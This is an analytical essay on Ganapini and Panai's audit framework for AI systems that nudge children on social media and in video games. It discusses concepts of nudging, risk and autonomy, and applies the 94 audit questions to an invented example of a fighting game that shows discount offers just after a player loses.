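# Ganapini and Panai's audit framework for AI systems that nudge children

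## What AI-nudging is and what the audit is meant to achieve

*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* is a white paper posted in April 2023 by Marianna Ganapini, a philosopher at Union College in New York State, and Enrico Panai, an AI ethicist and consultant in France. It covers social media and video games in which an AI system learns from data about each young user how to steer that user's choices. Ganapini and Panai call this AI-nudging and set out 94 questions that an outside auditor could ask companies that do it.

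The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab funded the work. In January 2022 it announced awards totalling over $500,000 for more than two dozen projects, including "An Audit for Children-Nudging: Games and Social Media", which was to produce an audit framework, best practices and ways of reducing risk. Ganapini was also a fellow at ForHumanity, a non-profit that develops independent audits of AI systems, and Panai sat on its board. Their work there probably explains why the framework is a long checklist in which each question comes with the kind of evidence to inspect, such as a contract, an internal manual or the code.

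The paper lays only the groundwork for an audit. It has no scoring scheme, so an auditor with all 94 answers could not use it to rank two companies or to declare that one of them had passed. Ganapini and Panai acknowledge that the framework has not yet been shown to be useful in practice and needs testing and validation.

### Four types of nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in a 2008 book of that name. A nudge is a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. Ganapini and Panai illustrate it with organ donation. A state can ask people to sign up as donors, or count everyone who has not opted out as a donor. People have the same two options under either rule, but many keep the default, so the opt-out rule produces more registered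 donors.

Registering more organ donors may not increase transplants by the same number. In *Master Class 2008*, a talk to technology executives and scientists, Thaler (2008) pointed out that French law presumes consent, but doctors still ask the relatives, who are more likely to overrule presumed consent than a stated wish. He preferred to make people tick yes or no to donation when they renew a driving licence.

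Ganapini and Panai distinguish four types of nudge by whether a person or an AI system devises the nudges and which of the two decides their order. To illustrate all four, suppose a video app sends its teenage users a bedtime notification.

In the simplest case, a designer writes one message that every user sees at ten o'clock, with a large button that closes the app and a small one that keeps it open. The designer can also plan a sequence, which Ganapini and Panai call a funnel. For example, the screen dims at a quarter to ten, the message appears at ten, and fifteen minutes later users see a note that most users of the same age have logged off. Both are digital nudges, the paper's term for nudges that human designers build into an interface, and in both cases every user gets the same ones.

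In AI-nudging, a system decides how to nudge each user. The designers might supply thirty messages, sounds and screen effects, and the system chooses which to send, when, and in what order, based on how that user reacted before. For example, one boy might get a soft chime at half past nine, while a girl might get a comparison with her peers three times a week because she responds to it.

In the fourth type, the system produces the nudge itself. Suppose the company has set it to raise the share of bedtime notifications that users tap. It writes a message for 10.40 p.m. that names a friend who is still online, because users with records like the girl's tend to tap messages with that combination of time and content. She taps it and stays on the app for half an hour. The bedtime reminder now keeps her awake, though no employee wrote it, saw it or intended that effect.

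Ganapini and Panai emphasize the reasoning behind a nudge. A designer who tells teenagers that their peers have logged off is relying on a theory that teenagers copy one another, which a psychologist can dispute. The AI system has only correlations, so someone who asks why the girl received that message at that minute can learn little more than that it worked on similar users. The third and fourth types also differ in what an auditor can inspect. With the third, an auditor can read a library of thirty items in an afternoon, even if the sequences drawn from it are too many to check. With the fourth, the system generates the nudges itself, so the auditor has nothing to read in advance and can only examine the logs afterwards, if the company keeps them.

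### Personal, hard to detect, perhaps intended by nobody

Others had already described much of this as hypernudging. Yeung (2016), the legal scholar who coined the word, compared a speed hump with Google Maps navigation in *'Hypernudge'*. Neither compels the driver, but the hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances, while the map uses live data on the car and the traffic to recalculate as soon as a driver ignores its suggestion. In a hypernudge, according to Yeung, the choices on display change continuously with the user's behaviour and with trends across all users, and the company also receives the data and can use them for other purposes. One such nudge at Facebook can reach millions of people at once. Yeung calls the technique extraordinarily strong, but infers this from how it works rather than from measured effects.

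Personalisation also makes AI-nudging hard to detect. Anyone can see a speed hump, and parents who compare notes will find that a fixed ten o'clock message is the same on every phone. They cannot check messages this way when the messages differ from child to child and from night to night. Thaler has since proposed three tests for an acceptable nudge: people can see it, they can easily opt out of it, and there is good reason to think it makes them better off. The 10.40 message fails the first and third tests. It probably fails the second too, because the app's makers do not know the mechanism exists and so are unlikely to have built a setting to turn it off.

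Yeung describes hypernudges as intentionally designed to influence the user in directions preferred by a "choice architect", the person or firm arranging the options. In the white paper, Ganapini and Panai allow that nobody designed a given nudge. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *Ethical Control and Trust with Marianna B. Ganapini*, Ganapini treats this as one of the two features that set AI-nudging apart. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in the white paper's description the system adjusts whatever variables it can to reach a goal, such as longer sessions or more purchases, and somebody at the company chose that goal. Nobody intended the message about the friend, but somebody decided to measure success by taps. An auditor who accepts "the system came up with it" as an answer has therefore not asked who chose the system's goal.

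The standard definition of a nudge does not fit this fourth type very well either, since it requires a predictable change in behaviour and here no human predicted the change. Ganapini and Panai therefore use a broader definition, which counts as a nudge any mechanism that intervenes in the flow of information to influence the receiver's decision. The receiver is whoever the action affects, in this case a child or teenager. This definition does not prejudge whether a nudge is benevolent or deceptive, but it covers almost everything in an app. In the interview, Ganapini said that even the sugar in a soft drink is, in a sense, a nudge.

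### Moral neutrality and moral inertia

If nudges are neither good nor bad in themselves, the audit needs another standard. Ganapini and Panai use moral neutrality, a state in which the use of nudges does not lead to moral harm. Moral inertia is the tendency of a system with enough safeguards to stay in that state. They apply both concepts to what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls a moral situation, the bounded setting in which an agent's action affects someone. Most AI audits follow a system through its development. Ganapini and Panai object that this ties the audit to one technology and overlooks the wider setting in which harm arises.

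In the interview, Ganapini explained inertia by contrasting it with movement. A system that keeps changing in unforeseen ways may become harmful, and guardrails slow that process. Her examples were pop-ups telling users that the system is currently nudging them or that they have spent five hours on a screen. She added that a system with such guardrails is not necessarily doing anything good, since the child has still spent the five hours, but it does less harm than it would without them.

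Ganapini also remarked that philosophers seldom use the term. Floridi, whom she and Panai credit with their theoretical foundations, does use it, but in a different sense. In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) observes that most actions are morally neutral and tend to stay so, because their effects are too small to matter or cancel out. When a driver speeds on the motorway, for example, the rest of the traffic may absorb the error, which Floridi calls resilience, or fault tolerance. A small act of charity can also come to nothing, and he calls environments where this happens to good actions morally inert. He recommends strengthening resilience and weakening inertia, so that potential harm stays below the threshold at which it matters and potential good rises above it. Ganapini and Panai want something closer to Floridi's resilience than to his inertia for children's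 apps. The choice of word matters because they also want the audit to reinforce any good effects of nudging, which inertia in Floridi's sense would prevent.

### Three accounts of risk

This kind of audit looks for risks, and Ganapini has explained "risk" in three ways. In the white paper, she and Panai treat a risk as a situation likely to lead away from the ethical goal. In her own summary two months later, also titled *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, Ganapini (2023) defined risk as the probability of causing harm and, following John Stuart Mill, harm as the violation of key interests and rights. In the interview, she said that risk in the framework means entropy, or how far a system is out of anyone's control, and expressly not the probability of harm.

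These definitions would lead an auditor to look for different things. Under the white paper's definition, the auditor asks what might move the company away from neutrality, and a missing safeguard counts as a finding even if no child has yet been harmed. The definition is flexible, but it defines risk entirely by reference to the goal, so a vague goal makes the risk vague too.

The definition by probability requires evidence about outcomes, such as how many children fall asleep later on nights when the notification arrives, and how much later. The auditor would need the company's own experiments or independent studies for this, as well as an agreed view of which interests count as key. Ganapini adds that several low-risk factors can combine into a high risk, so separate estimates for each feature would not be enough.

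Under the entropy account, the auditor looks for what the company does not know. The auditor checks which nudges went out untested, whether the system can generate messages that no one reviews, and whether anyone would notice if one group of users began to behave strangely. Ganapini told Pondering AI that a company that releases an untested feature does not know what will happen, and that its moral responsibility lies in that lack of knowledge, even if the results turn out to be excellent.

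The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same app. Suppose a company has tested, logged and approved a designer's notification that reliably keeps fourteen-year-olds up for another forty minutes. Its entropy is close to nil, but its probability of harm is high. An AI-generated message on its first evening in use has high entropy and a probability of harm that no one can yet state. For AI-nudging proper, the entropy account is more usable because it gives the auditor something to inspect before harm shows up in statistics. But an auditor who used it alone would approve even the most deliberate exploitation, provided the company kept good records. An auditor needs both accounts, and the best argument for the white paper's wording may be that it is loose enough to cover both.

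### Whether a nudge can be neutral

Thaler and Sunstein would object to the goal itself. In a passage of their book reprinted as Thrive Global's *The Cafeteria*, they imagine Carolyn, who runs school canteens and finds that rearranging the food changes how much of an item children eat by as much as 25 percent (an invented figure). She could arrange the food at random, which they grant is "in one sense neutral", but then children at some schools will eat worse than children at others. She could try to give the children what they would choose on their own, but what they choose depends on the arrangement. The food has to be in some order, and every order influences somebody. Sunstein (2015), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, concludes that it makes sense to object to particular nudges but not to nudging in general. If neutrality meant leaving children's choices alone, no app could achieve it, because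 even switching the bedtime notification off would have effects.

Ganapini and Panai could plausibly reply that by neutrality they mean the absence of harm, and that an arrangement can influence a child a great deal without harming her. Floridi reasons similarly when he counts any absence of evil as goodness, including neutral states. The reply also fits Ganapini's remark about the five hours on a screen, where the safeguard is meant to limit harm rather than do good.

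It answers the objection as Thaler and Sunstein put it, but it does not justify everything in the white paper. Ganapini and Panai want auditors to check that nudges serve the child's best interests and to reinforce those that do. A notification that gets teenagers to sleep earlier benefits them, but a standard that only rules out harm gives no reason to prefer it to a harmless notification that does nothing. The framework uses a single name for two goals, preventing harm and promoting good, even though a company could fully meet the first and ignore the second.

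Harm also needs a point of comparison. Suppose the girl in the example sleeps half an hour less than she would without the notification, but longer than she did under last year's design. Whether the app has harmed her depends on which of the two is the baseline, and, as in the canteen example, there is no natural arrangement to measure from. Mill's notion of key interests helps because it sets a minimum that does not depend on any earlier design: enough sleep, privacy, and not losing money to a trick. Above that minimum, the auditor still has to decide how much influence is too much. Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016) gives a reason for caution, because it argues that interactions that are each morally neutral can add up to an outcome that is not. Five minutes of lost sleep is negligible on any one night, but an auditor who assesses each notification separately could approve them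 all and miss their combined effect on a child over a school year.

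## First case: social media feeds and why children are easier to steer

In their first case, Ganapini and Panai count both a social media feed's recommendations and their order as AI-nudges. A recommendation system records what each user watches, likes and skips, and uses these records to choose and order the next items. A teenager can still search for something else or close the app, so she keeps all her options, but she will almost certainly see the top item and will probably never reach the two-hundredth. Because companies use these systems to increase engagement, Ganapini and Panai expect the content to become more relevant, more gratifying and therefore more addictive.

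Ganapini and Panai conclude that AI-nudging becomes a problem when it worsens existing risks, but not that social media feeds that use it are wrong. They list five risk factors for social media: a complex data-driven system, an open environment, slow detection of anomalies, users' limited understanding, and their limited self-control and decision-making.

### Risks in the platform

Unlike a feed that shows the newest posts first, a feed that learns from data is unpredictable, because its selection depends on the past reactions of many users and changes as the child reacts. Ganapini and Panai therefore treat complexity as a risk factor. They add that such a feed is hard to escape because it keeps adjusting to hold the user's interest. The harms they list are disturbing content, addiction, "rabbit holes" (long runs of similar content the user never set out to find) and a lack of transparency.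 They suggest "take a break" prompts, nudges towards healthier choices, and a signal to parents when AI-nudges are in use on a child's phone.

Even a company that understood its recommendation system perfectly would not control what people post. Friends, strangers and automated accounts all add material, and different children read the same post in different ways. This openness lets in bullying, sexual material and the sharing of private pictures, which are harder to police when the system arranges posts differently for each user. Ganapini and Panai accept that no company can remove these risks entirely, and ask companies to assess those that remain. They want stricter rules on who may follow or befriend minors, and on making minors' photos and videos public. These rules work only if the company knows who is a minor, so a twelve-year-old who registers as an adult gets no protection from them.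 Ganapini and Panai themselves cite research by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that some young people lie about their age when they sign up.

Companies are slow to detect anomalies partly because feeds are personalised. A company needs a lot of data on usual behaviour to recognise unusual behaviour, and if every teenager sees a different feed, it has few comparable cases. A girl whose feed has filled up with dieting videos may look like any other user with a strong interest. The company can ban some types of content, but Ganapini and Panai consider this imprecise and impossible at scale. They fear that children in trouble will feel lonely and find no help. They propose support from developmental psychologists, media literacy lessons in schools and company funding for independent research. All three might help a child who is already struggling, but none would make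 the company notice her sooner. The audit questions are more useful here because they cover how often the company looks for anomalies and whether it monitors children separately.

### Understanding and autonomy

The other two risk factors concern the users, and Ganapini and Panai give an example of each. In the example about understanding, a system detects a girl's interests and steers her to influencers who promote a stereotyped version of femininity. She may mistake the sexualised stereotype for a norm and feel she has to conform. Willpower would not protect her, because she has misunderstood what she is seeing. Ganapini and Panai also list anxiety, depression and an inability to use privacy settings among the harms. They propose parental supervision, interfaces designed for minors and a compulsory media literacy course for minors who open an account.

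In the example about autonomy, a system easily nudges teenagers into sharing private information, which raises their risk of meeting sexual predators online. These teenagers may know that strangers can read their posts, but Ganapini and Panai think they lack self-control and a settled set of values and choices to refer back to. The harms include lost sleep, self-harm and choices that the system has in effect made for the child. The remedies are again "take a break" prompts, along with telling the child and the parents in real time that the system is nudging.

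A talking doll can exploit both weaknesses at once. Smith and de Villiers-Botha, in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone*, describe Hello Barbie, a smart toy that went on sale in 2015 and has since left the market. In one game, the doll asked which shops in an imaginary town the child's relatives would run. If the child said her father would like the pet shop, the doll asked about his favourite animals. A small child is unlikely to understand that the doll is recording her for later analysis, or to refuse a question from a toy she has grown fond of.

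Smith and de Villiers-Botha, philosophers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, have a fuller theory of autonomy than the white paper. They divide a decision into an exploration phase, in which a person forms desires, values and emotions over many years, and an application phase, in which the person decides. Someone raised in an isolated cult may decide freely in the application phase, but the cult has supplied all the values behind the decision. A bedtime notification interferes with the application phase. The influencers interfere with the exploration phase, because they can shape the values behind thousands of later decisions even if they don't change any particular decision today.

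On this account, the girl's case is also about autonomy, and it may be more serious than the photo-sharing case because a belief about how women should behave can last for decades, while sharing a photo is a single bad decision. An auditor who treats her case as a problem of understanding would check whether she can interpret the posts, and could overlook how seeing them for several years affects her.

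Ganapini told Pondering AI that nudging is "a little bit autonomy-undermining", but not completely, because it does not force anyone. That seems right for a single nudge, but it is less reassuring for a feed that a child uses every day while she is forming her values. Still, parents, teachers and books also shape children's values, so influence alone cannot be the objection. Smith and de Villiers-Botha require only relative freedom from interference. They consider interference legitimate if it benefits the child or protects society, and if the party responsible has a mandate and is accountable for the results, but most commercial feeds meet neither condition.

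### How low risks add up

Ganapini treats AI-nudging as one risk factor among many, but neither her summary nor the white paper has a formula for how low risks combine into a high one. A simple example with invented figures shows how they could.

Suppose a feed shows a thirteen-year-old one video promoting extreme dieting in the first week, and doubles the number after every week in which she watches them to the end. She always does, and the company notices only after five weeks, when she has seen 31 videos (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). She would have seen five if the feed had not learned from her, or if she had recognised what the videos were promoting and scrolled past. If the company had noticed after a week, she would have seen one. An auditor who examined the feed's learning, the girl's judgement and the speed of detection separately might consider each a small risk.

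The example supports Ganapini's refusal to judge a technology in isolation, since the same feed is much less dangerous for a user who scrolls past. It also gives a company several places to intervene. But the company chose a feed that learns, and the company decides how often to check for problems, while the girl has no control over being thirteen. Responsibility should therefore not be divided evenly, even though the analysis attributes the risk to five factors.

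The framework also counts some of the same risk twice. Ganapini and Panai say that AI-nudging worsens the other risk factors, but their first factor, a complex data-driven system, is largely AI-nudging itself. They can consistently call AI-enhanced nudges "intrinsically more risky" while denying that nudges have any moral value in themselves, because a risky activity need not be wrong. With children, however, the distinction between risky and wrong makes little practical difference. Almost every young user has limited understanding and self-control to some degree, and Ganapini accepts that any nudging of children raises the level of risk and requires safeguards.

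### Whether adults can resist and children cannot

Ganapini and Panai write that adults can often overcome a nudge if they want to, but research shows this is "hardly ever the case for children and adolescents". They cite a review by the psychologists Dustin Albert and Laurence Steinberg, and a 2013 article by Dansereau, Knight and Flynn.

*Judgment and Decision Making in Adolescence* (Albert and Steinberg, 2011) reviews a decade of research, much of it on drinking, smoking, sex and dangerous driving, but does not test nudges. It reports that adolescents reason about as well as adults by age 15 or 16 and judge most risks in much the same way. Many adolescents, perhaps most, make remarkably competent decisions in a variety of areas. Self-control matures later, with impulse control improving into the twenties and resistance to peer influence growing until at least 18. Sensitivity to rewards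 peaks in adolescence.

The review describes a 2005 experiment by Gardner and Steinberg that shows how much the situation can affect risk-taking. Participants with average ages of 14, 19 and 37 played a driving game that made them decide whether to run yellow lights and risk a crash. The researchers randomly assigned them to play alone or with two people of their own age in the room. When playing alone, all three age groups took about the same number of risks. With peers present, the youngest group took twice as many risks as when alone and the middle group took about 50 percent more, while the adults did not change.

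This is a reason to worry about the message that names a friend who is still online. A fourteen-year-old might ignore a plain invitation to keep watching as easily as her mother would, but find it harder to ignore one that mentions her friends. The experiment had real peers in the room, though, and a name on a screen may have a weaker effect.

Other nudges probably work better on adults. Many rely on framing, which means describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. Adults tend to take risks to avoid a loss but play safe when they could gain something. According to *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, this effect emerges between childhood and adulthood. Young children choose roughly by expected value, provided researchers show them the odds with concrete props such as spinners and toy prizes. *Risk and Rationality in Adolescent Decision Making* also reports that some biases grow with age,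 and lists this among the counterintuitive findings that any theory of risk-taking has to explain. Ganapini and Panai argue that children are more exposed to nudges because nudges exploit biases, but the evidence on framing suggests that children are less exposed to nudges of this kind.

The bias toward stereotypes also grows during adolescence. Albert and Steinberg describe problems in which people must guess whether a perky, outgoing girl is a cheerleader or a member of the band. Older adolescents rely more on the stereotype and less on the fact that more girls are in the band. Guessing someone's hobby differs from adopting a norm, but the finding suggests that the girl in the white paper will not simply grow out of stereotypes.

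The other citation is an odd choice for a claim that young people can hardly ever resist, because the research group that uses its model of decision-making expects teenagers to learn to steer themselves. According to TCU Institute of Behavioral Research's *The Adolescent Project*, the model in the 2013 article underlies a course for teenagers in treatment for drug use. One part of the course, called "Nudges", teaches them to invent and use cues that prompt them to think about their own thinking. The researchers followed 519 adolescents in six treatment programmes, of whom 238 took the course and 281 received only the usual treatment. Those who took it improved more in decision-making, including self-awareness and goal-setting. However, the study compared teenagers admitted before the course began with those admitted afterwards, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the difference.

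Smith and de Villiers-Botha, whom Ganapini and Panai cite elsewhere on children's limited understanding, don't provide the missing evidence either. Their article is philosophical and reports no experiment of its own, and they write only that adults can "presumably" avoid hypernudges or counter them by reflection. As evidence that feeds can change how people feel, they cite an experiment in which Facebook filtered users' news feeds to show negative content. They call it successful and say it affected more than 300,000 people, but it did not compare children with adults.

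Ordinary nudges leave most people's behaviour unchanged. *Ethical Considerations When Applying Behavioural Science in Projects Focused on Children*, a UNICEF discussion paper by Tindall, Hayward and colleagues (2021), cites an analysis of 349 behavioural interventions that reached 24 million people and improved outcomes by 8.1 percent on average. These were public policy measures, not feeds that learn from each user, so the figure does not show how strong AI-nudging is. But it suggests that "hardly ever" is an exaggeration for nudges in general.

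An average can also hide the children most affected by a nudge. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* attributes risk-taking from poor self-control mainly to differences between individuals, which appear early in life and can last well into adulthood. If so, most fifteen-year-olds may cope with a given nudge while a minority cannot. A fixed nudge treats both groups alike, but a system that learns from each user's reactions will send more nudges to the users who respond, even if nobody designed it to target impulsive children. This risk to a minority is a stronger argument for special protection against AI-nudging than the claim that all children are helpless, and it is why an auditor should ask for results by subgroup.

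The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the white paper's. Before about 15, children are still developing both their reasoning and their self-control. From about 16, reasoning is less of a problem, but friends and quick rewards can still overwhelm a teenager's judgement. This continues after 18. STEPS for Youth's *What Is Unique About Adolescent Decision-Making* (2026) counts ages 10 to 25 as adolescence, and the students in the driving experiment, whose average age was 19, still took more risks when they were with others.

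### What the remedies can do

The age pattern affects which remedies work, because information improves understanding much more than self-control. A media literacy course could teach an eleven-year-old that an influencer is selling something, but it would do less for a sixteen-year-old who stays up until one in the morning and probably already knows she will be tired.

"Take a break" prompts are meant for teenagers. Ganapini and Panai support them by citing a 2021 announcement by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. A company's announcement can be evidence that it offers or plans a tool, but not that teenagers follow the prompts or sleep longer. In the later interview, Ganapini said she wished something like her five-hour pop-up already existed.

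The effect may be weak, because the prompt asks a teenager to stop and reflect while the feed offers an immediate reward tailored to her tastes. Albert and Steinberg report that adolescents' stated intentions poorly predict the risks they take when an opportunity arises. They also caution that young people who take a risk and come to no harm may stop believing the warnings. A girl who has dismissed forty prompts without noticing any consequence has learned that she can ignore them. Since perceived benefits predict adolescents' behaviour better than perceived risks do, a prompt might work better if it offered something attractive instead of a warning.

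A convincing test would randomly assign teenagers to receive the prompts or not, then measure their sleep and total screen time across all devices. Counting the prompts shown, or even how often users closed the app, would not be enough, because a teenager can close one app and open another.

Parental supervision also rests on a 2022 announcement by Mosseri. Ganapini would like parents to be constantly informed, for example when AI-nudges are in use or when a child has played for more than a certain number of hours. This is reasonable for a nine-year-old if the parents have time to read the alerts and know what to do about them, but it could itself undermine a sixteen-year-old's autonomy. Smith and de Villiers-Botha point out that children gain more say over particular areas of their lives as they grow up, and that paternalism becomes harder to justify. Tindall and colleagues, who consulted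 74 children and young people in Australia, Chile and Ghana, would also ask children what behaviour an intervention should encourage. They want children to be able to opt out easily, raise objections and see what came of them.

Using nudges for good is more controversial. Ganapini suggests that an app could encourage children to take walks or see their friends in person. Smith and de Villiers-Botha would forbid companies to do this, even when an app detects signs of depression and nudges a teenager to talk to her parents. They agree that she might benefit, but argue that a private company has no mandate to steer her and cannot be held properly accountable. An independent audit could make the company more accountable, but would not give it a mandate. A drawback of their position is that the company may be the only party that has noticed she is unwell. They leave open whether the company should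 have to inform a suitable authority instead.

The white paper's most promising safeguard for social media, turning profiling off by default, appears among its audit questions but not in its list of remedies. A system cannot tailor nudges to a child without a profile of her, so this default would remove much of the mechanism instead of warning people about it. It would also protect children by using people's tendency to keep defaults, as seen in organ donation. But the audit question allows profiling that the company has "examined and justified", and a company whose product is a personalised feed will easily write a justification.

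## Second case: a video game put through the audit questions

Many video games sell things to children while they play, so the company's interest is easier to see than in a social media feed. In their second case, Ganapini and Panai focus mainly on dark patterns, interface designs that push users into choices that benefit the company at the users' expense. Temporal dark patterns keep children playing longer than they otherwise would. Monetary ones get them to spend more, for example through small in-game purchases. Others rely on social rewards, such as a bonus for inviting friends to a platform with a monthly fee.

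Designers can build all of these by hand, but an AI system can also learn which ones work on which child. The white paper has little evidence on how much difference this makes. Its most striking case of overspending is a 19-year-old, legally an adult, who spent $17,000 on in-game purchases, and Ganapini and Panai do not say that AI was involved in the offers.

They recommend a pause function, spending limits, healthy choices as the default and, as with social media, real-time disclosure to the child and the parents. They also ask companies not to focus exclusively on goals such as profitability, which lead to dark patterns. They list slow detection of anomalies as a risk factor for social media but not for games. A game company may find anomalies faster because it charges every purchase to an account, but only if somebody checks the accounts one by one.

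### How the audit is built

The audit is based on Floridi's model of a moral situation, which has seven parts. To illustrate them, suppose a company runs a fighting game for 11-year-olds. Its designers have written twelve discount offers, and an AI system chooses which one to show each player and when. The company has set the system to raise revenue, and the system has learned to show the offers just after a player loses.

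The agent is the system that makes the offers, the receiver is a boy who has just lost a fight, and the action is the offer on his screen. The agent and the receiver each have a "shell", a partial picture of the world. The system's shell contains the boy's defeats and purchases, but not whose money he is spending. The boy may believe that he got the discount by luck. The model also includes the facts the agent has about the situation, such as the boy's registered age, and the "envelope" within which the situation develops. The infosphere, Floridi's term for the wider information environment, surrounds all of this and here includes the boy's friends and the other games they play.

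Ganapini and Panai group these parts into four families of criteria. They do not say which of their 20 headings belongs to which family, but the content suggests the following division.

| Family | Parts of the moral situation | Headings | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The agent's shell, the facts it has, the envelope, the infosphere | 1–7 | 30 |
| Agent | The agent | 8–10 | 8 |
| Receiver | The child and the child's shell | 11–18 | 25 |
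| Information process | The action, including the nudge | 19–20 | 31 |

The oversight questions deal with the company's ethics committee, its code of ethics, staff training and legal compliance. Some questions placed elsewhere could just as well count as oversight, such as those under headings 12 to 14, which cover how the company finds and deals with anomalies. Two questions about expert review appear in almost the same words under both oversight and information process.

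For 64 of the 94 questions, the auditor inspects a document, such as a risk assessment or a public statement. Another 22 require physical testing, seven require inspecting the code or design, and one requires inspecting logs. Most of these categories also appear in ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023), which defines physical testing broadly. The auditor can run a technical test, watch the system at work, or just examine records of past events.

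### Discounts after a defeat

Suppose the game has 10,000 players who together spend $20,000 a month, an average of $2 each. Few parents would worry about that amount, but 100 of the players (1 percent) spend $80 each, for a total of $8,000, or 40 percent of the money. The other 9,900 spend about $1.21 each. Even if those 100 doubled their spending, the average would rise only to $2.80.

An auditor is most likely to find them through Question 12.7, which covers monitoring outliers. Question 12.6 covers subgroups defined by traits such as race and gender, so it could miss them, because the 100 may have nothing in common except that they buy when they lose. The evidence for both questions is the internal procedure manual. An auditor who read there that the company reviews unusual accounts every month might be satisfied without learning about the $80. ForHumanity would not accept a high-level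 policy as proof, and wants procedures detailed enough to show that the company carries them out. The auditor should also ask for a list of accounts ranked by spending.

For question 15.3, the auditor tests how accurately the company identifies players' ages. If 40 of the 100 registered as adults, a spending limit for children would not apply to them. According to Mondaq, the UK's Information Commissioner, John Edwards, has said that asking users to declare their age is not enough.

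Question 19.4 asks for a catalogue of designed nudges, which the ethics committee should have approved. The company provides its twelve offers, and each looks innocent. For example, 20 percent off a shield is a fair discount at any time of day. To answer Questions 19.5 and 19.6, the auditor examines the code and finds that the system decides when each child sees an offer but does not invent the offers. The committee has therefore approved the offers but not their timing, which takes advantage of the child's defeat.

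Even the code may not reveal this. It would show that the system tries to raise revenue and uses defeats as an input, but the system learns from data to target players who have just lost. To find this pattern, the auditor would have to compare the times of offers and defeats in the logs, and the only question that names logs as evidence is 8.1, on how many agents can act at once. Outsiders can inspect fixed menus without access to logs. Ofcom's *Behavioural audit of parental controls on gaming platforms* (2026), for example, examined the steps users go through to set parental controls on four platforms. The same method would not work for personalised offers, because a test account receives only its own.

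Questions 20.7 and 20.10 are easier to check. The auditor plays the game, loses, and looks for an on-screen notice that the system is nudging and a message to the parents. This game has neither, so the parents may first learn of the purchases from a bank statement. The white paper recommends alerting parents when a child's behaviour is unexpected. But if a boy has spent $80 every month since he started, another $80 is not unexpected for him, so the alert should compare his spending with other players'.

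An alert also needs an explanation, which question 20.12 covers. EconoTimes' *UK Presses Game Industry to Tighten Loot-Box Safeguards for Children* (2026) reports on a study for the British government that surveyed more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children. The study found that 45 percent of the children had spent money on loot boxes, which contain random items, and that a third of the parents lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes.

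Under question 20.16, the auditor checks whether nudges keep users engaged beyond the company's key risk indicators. This assumes the company has set some, such as a nightly purchase limit after which the offers stop. If its only target is revenue, the 100 players count as a success.

Question 20.20, on turning profiling off by default, lets the company justify exceptions, but the accompanying note allows only profiling that the game itself needs. A fighting game may need a record of the boy's skill to find him a fair opponent, but not a record of how readily he buys after losing.

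For question 20.21, the auditor looks for nudges that lead children to lower their privacy settings, such as free coins for sharing their location. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025) has also considered such nudges in its work on location data. Of the 32 platforms it assessed, 13 social media and video-sharing platforms allowed children to share their location.

Finally, question 20.22 asks whether the company has looked for nudges that harm children, and 20.23 whether its nudges serve their best interests. A discount saves the boy money only if he would have bought the shield anyway. The company could test whether its offers increase spending by switching them off after defeats for 50 of the 100 players, chosen at random. If those 50 spent an average of $20 in the next month and the others still spent $80, the offers would account for about $60 per child. A month is too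 short to detect lasting effects, and the note to question 20.22 recommends links with an independent centre that monitors children over the medium to long term.

### What makes a nudge acceptable

Ganapini and Panai's questions imply criteria for an acceptable nudge, though they don't list them separately. The nudge should serve the child's best interests and should not lead the child to give up privacy. The company should disclose it, have experts in child development review it, and monitor its effects.

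The discount could meet all of these criteria except best interests. The company could put a red light on the screen, hire a psychologist, track every purchase and ask for no extra data, and it would still be selling to a boy because he has just lost. The best interests criterion therefore matters most, but the concept is vague. Ganapini and Panai's list of interests, which they say is incomplete, includes safety, health, family relationships and privacy, but not money. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children*, find the term similarly vague in the wider literature. They also cite a survey of 188 AI systems for children, which found that developers had evaluated almost all of them only by technical measures such as accuracy.

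Disclosure may achieve less than the white paper suggests. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, cite research in which making a nudge visible did not make it less effective, and conclude that designers have no good reason to hide nudges. But if a visible nudge works just as well as a hidden one, the red light will not protect the boy. The research concerned cybersecurity decisions, so it may not apply to a child who has just lost a fight.

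Nallur and colleagues would reject the discount earlier, because they require a nudge to bring the user a distinct and measurable benefit, and they rule out economic incentives. A large discount is not a nudge on Thaler and Sunstein's definition either, though its timing could be. The method Nallur and colleagues propose also relies on questions, but developers answer them while gathering requirements, designing the system and deploying it. In their example, an electronic wallet that recommends investments, developers must state which bias each nudge targets and at which decision. The white paper has no such question, and adding one would be useful. A designer who had to write "we make the offer when the child is upset about losing" might reconsider the offer. But if the AI system found the timing by itself, nobody could have given that answer at the design stage, so the company would need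 to ask the question again after release.

The white paper says only that alerts should suit the child's age. The UK Children's Code, a set of standards for online services that use children's data, is more specific. According to the ICO's *Nudge techniques*, which sets out the relevant standard, children up to five should get rules without explanations, and the design should steer them towards keeping high privacy settings or asking an adult. If a child aged 10 to 12 tries to change those settings, the service should explain the risk and suggest involving a parent. It should also encourage breaks and let the child pause and save in the middle of a level. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the service should point to other sources of support as well as parents.

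But the standard only forbids nudges that lead children to hand over unnecessary data, weaken their privacy protections or lie about their age. The discount does none of these, so the audit goes further than the standard. The code has applied since September 2021. According to the ICO's *The Children's Code*, the guidance is under review because of a data law passed in June 2025, but the ICO's *Using children's information* says services that follow the code are likely to meet the new duty to protect children.

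Age ratings deal with spending more directly. The legal blog MediaWrites explains that PEGI, the European rating system for games, changed its criteria for games submitted from June 2026. A game with time-limited offers now gets a rating of at least 12, or 7 if spending is off until a parent turns it on. If the fighting game's discounts expired after ten minutes, a new version would be rated above its players' age unless the company turned spending off by default, which is the kind of healthy default that Ganapini and Panai recommend. But the rating would be the same whether the game showed these offers to every player or saved them for children who had just lost. According to PEGI (2026), Apple's iOS and the PC game store Steam do not use its ratings.

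### Procedures without a pass mark

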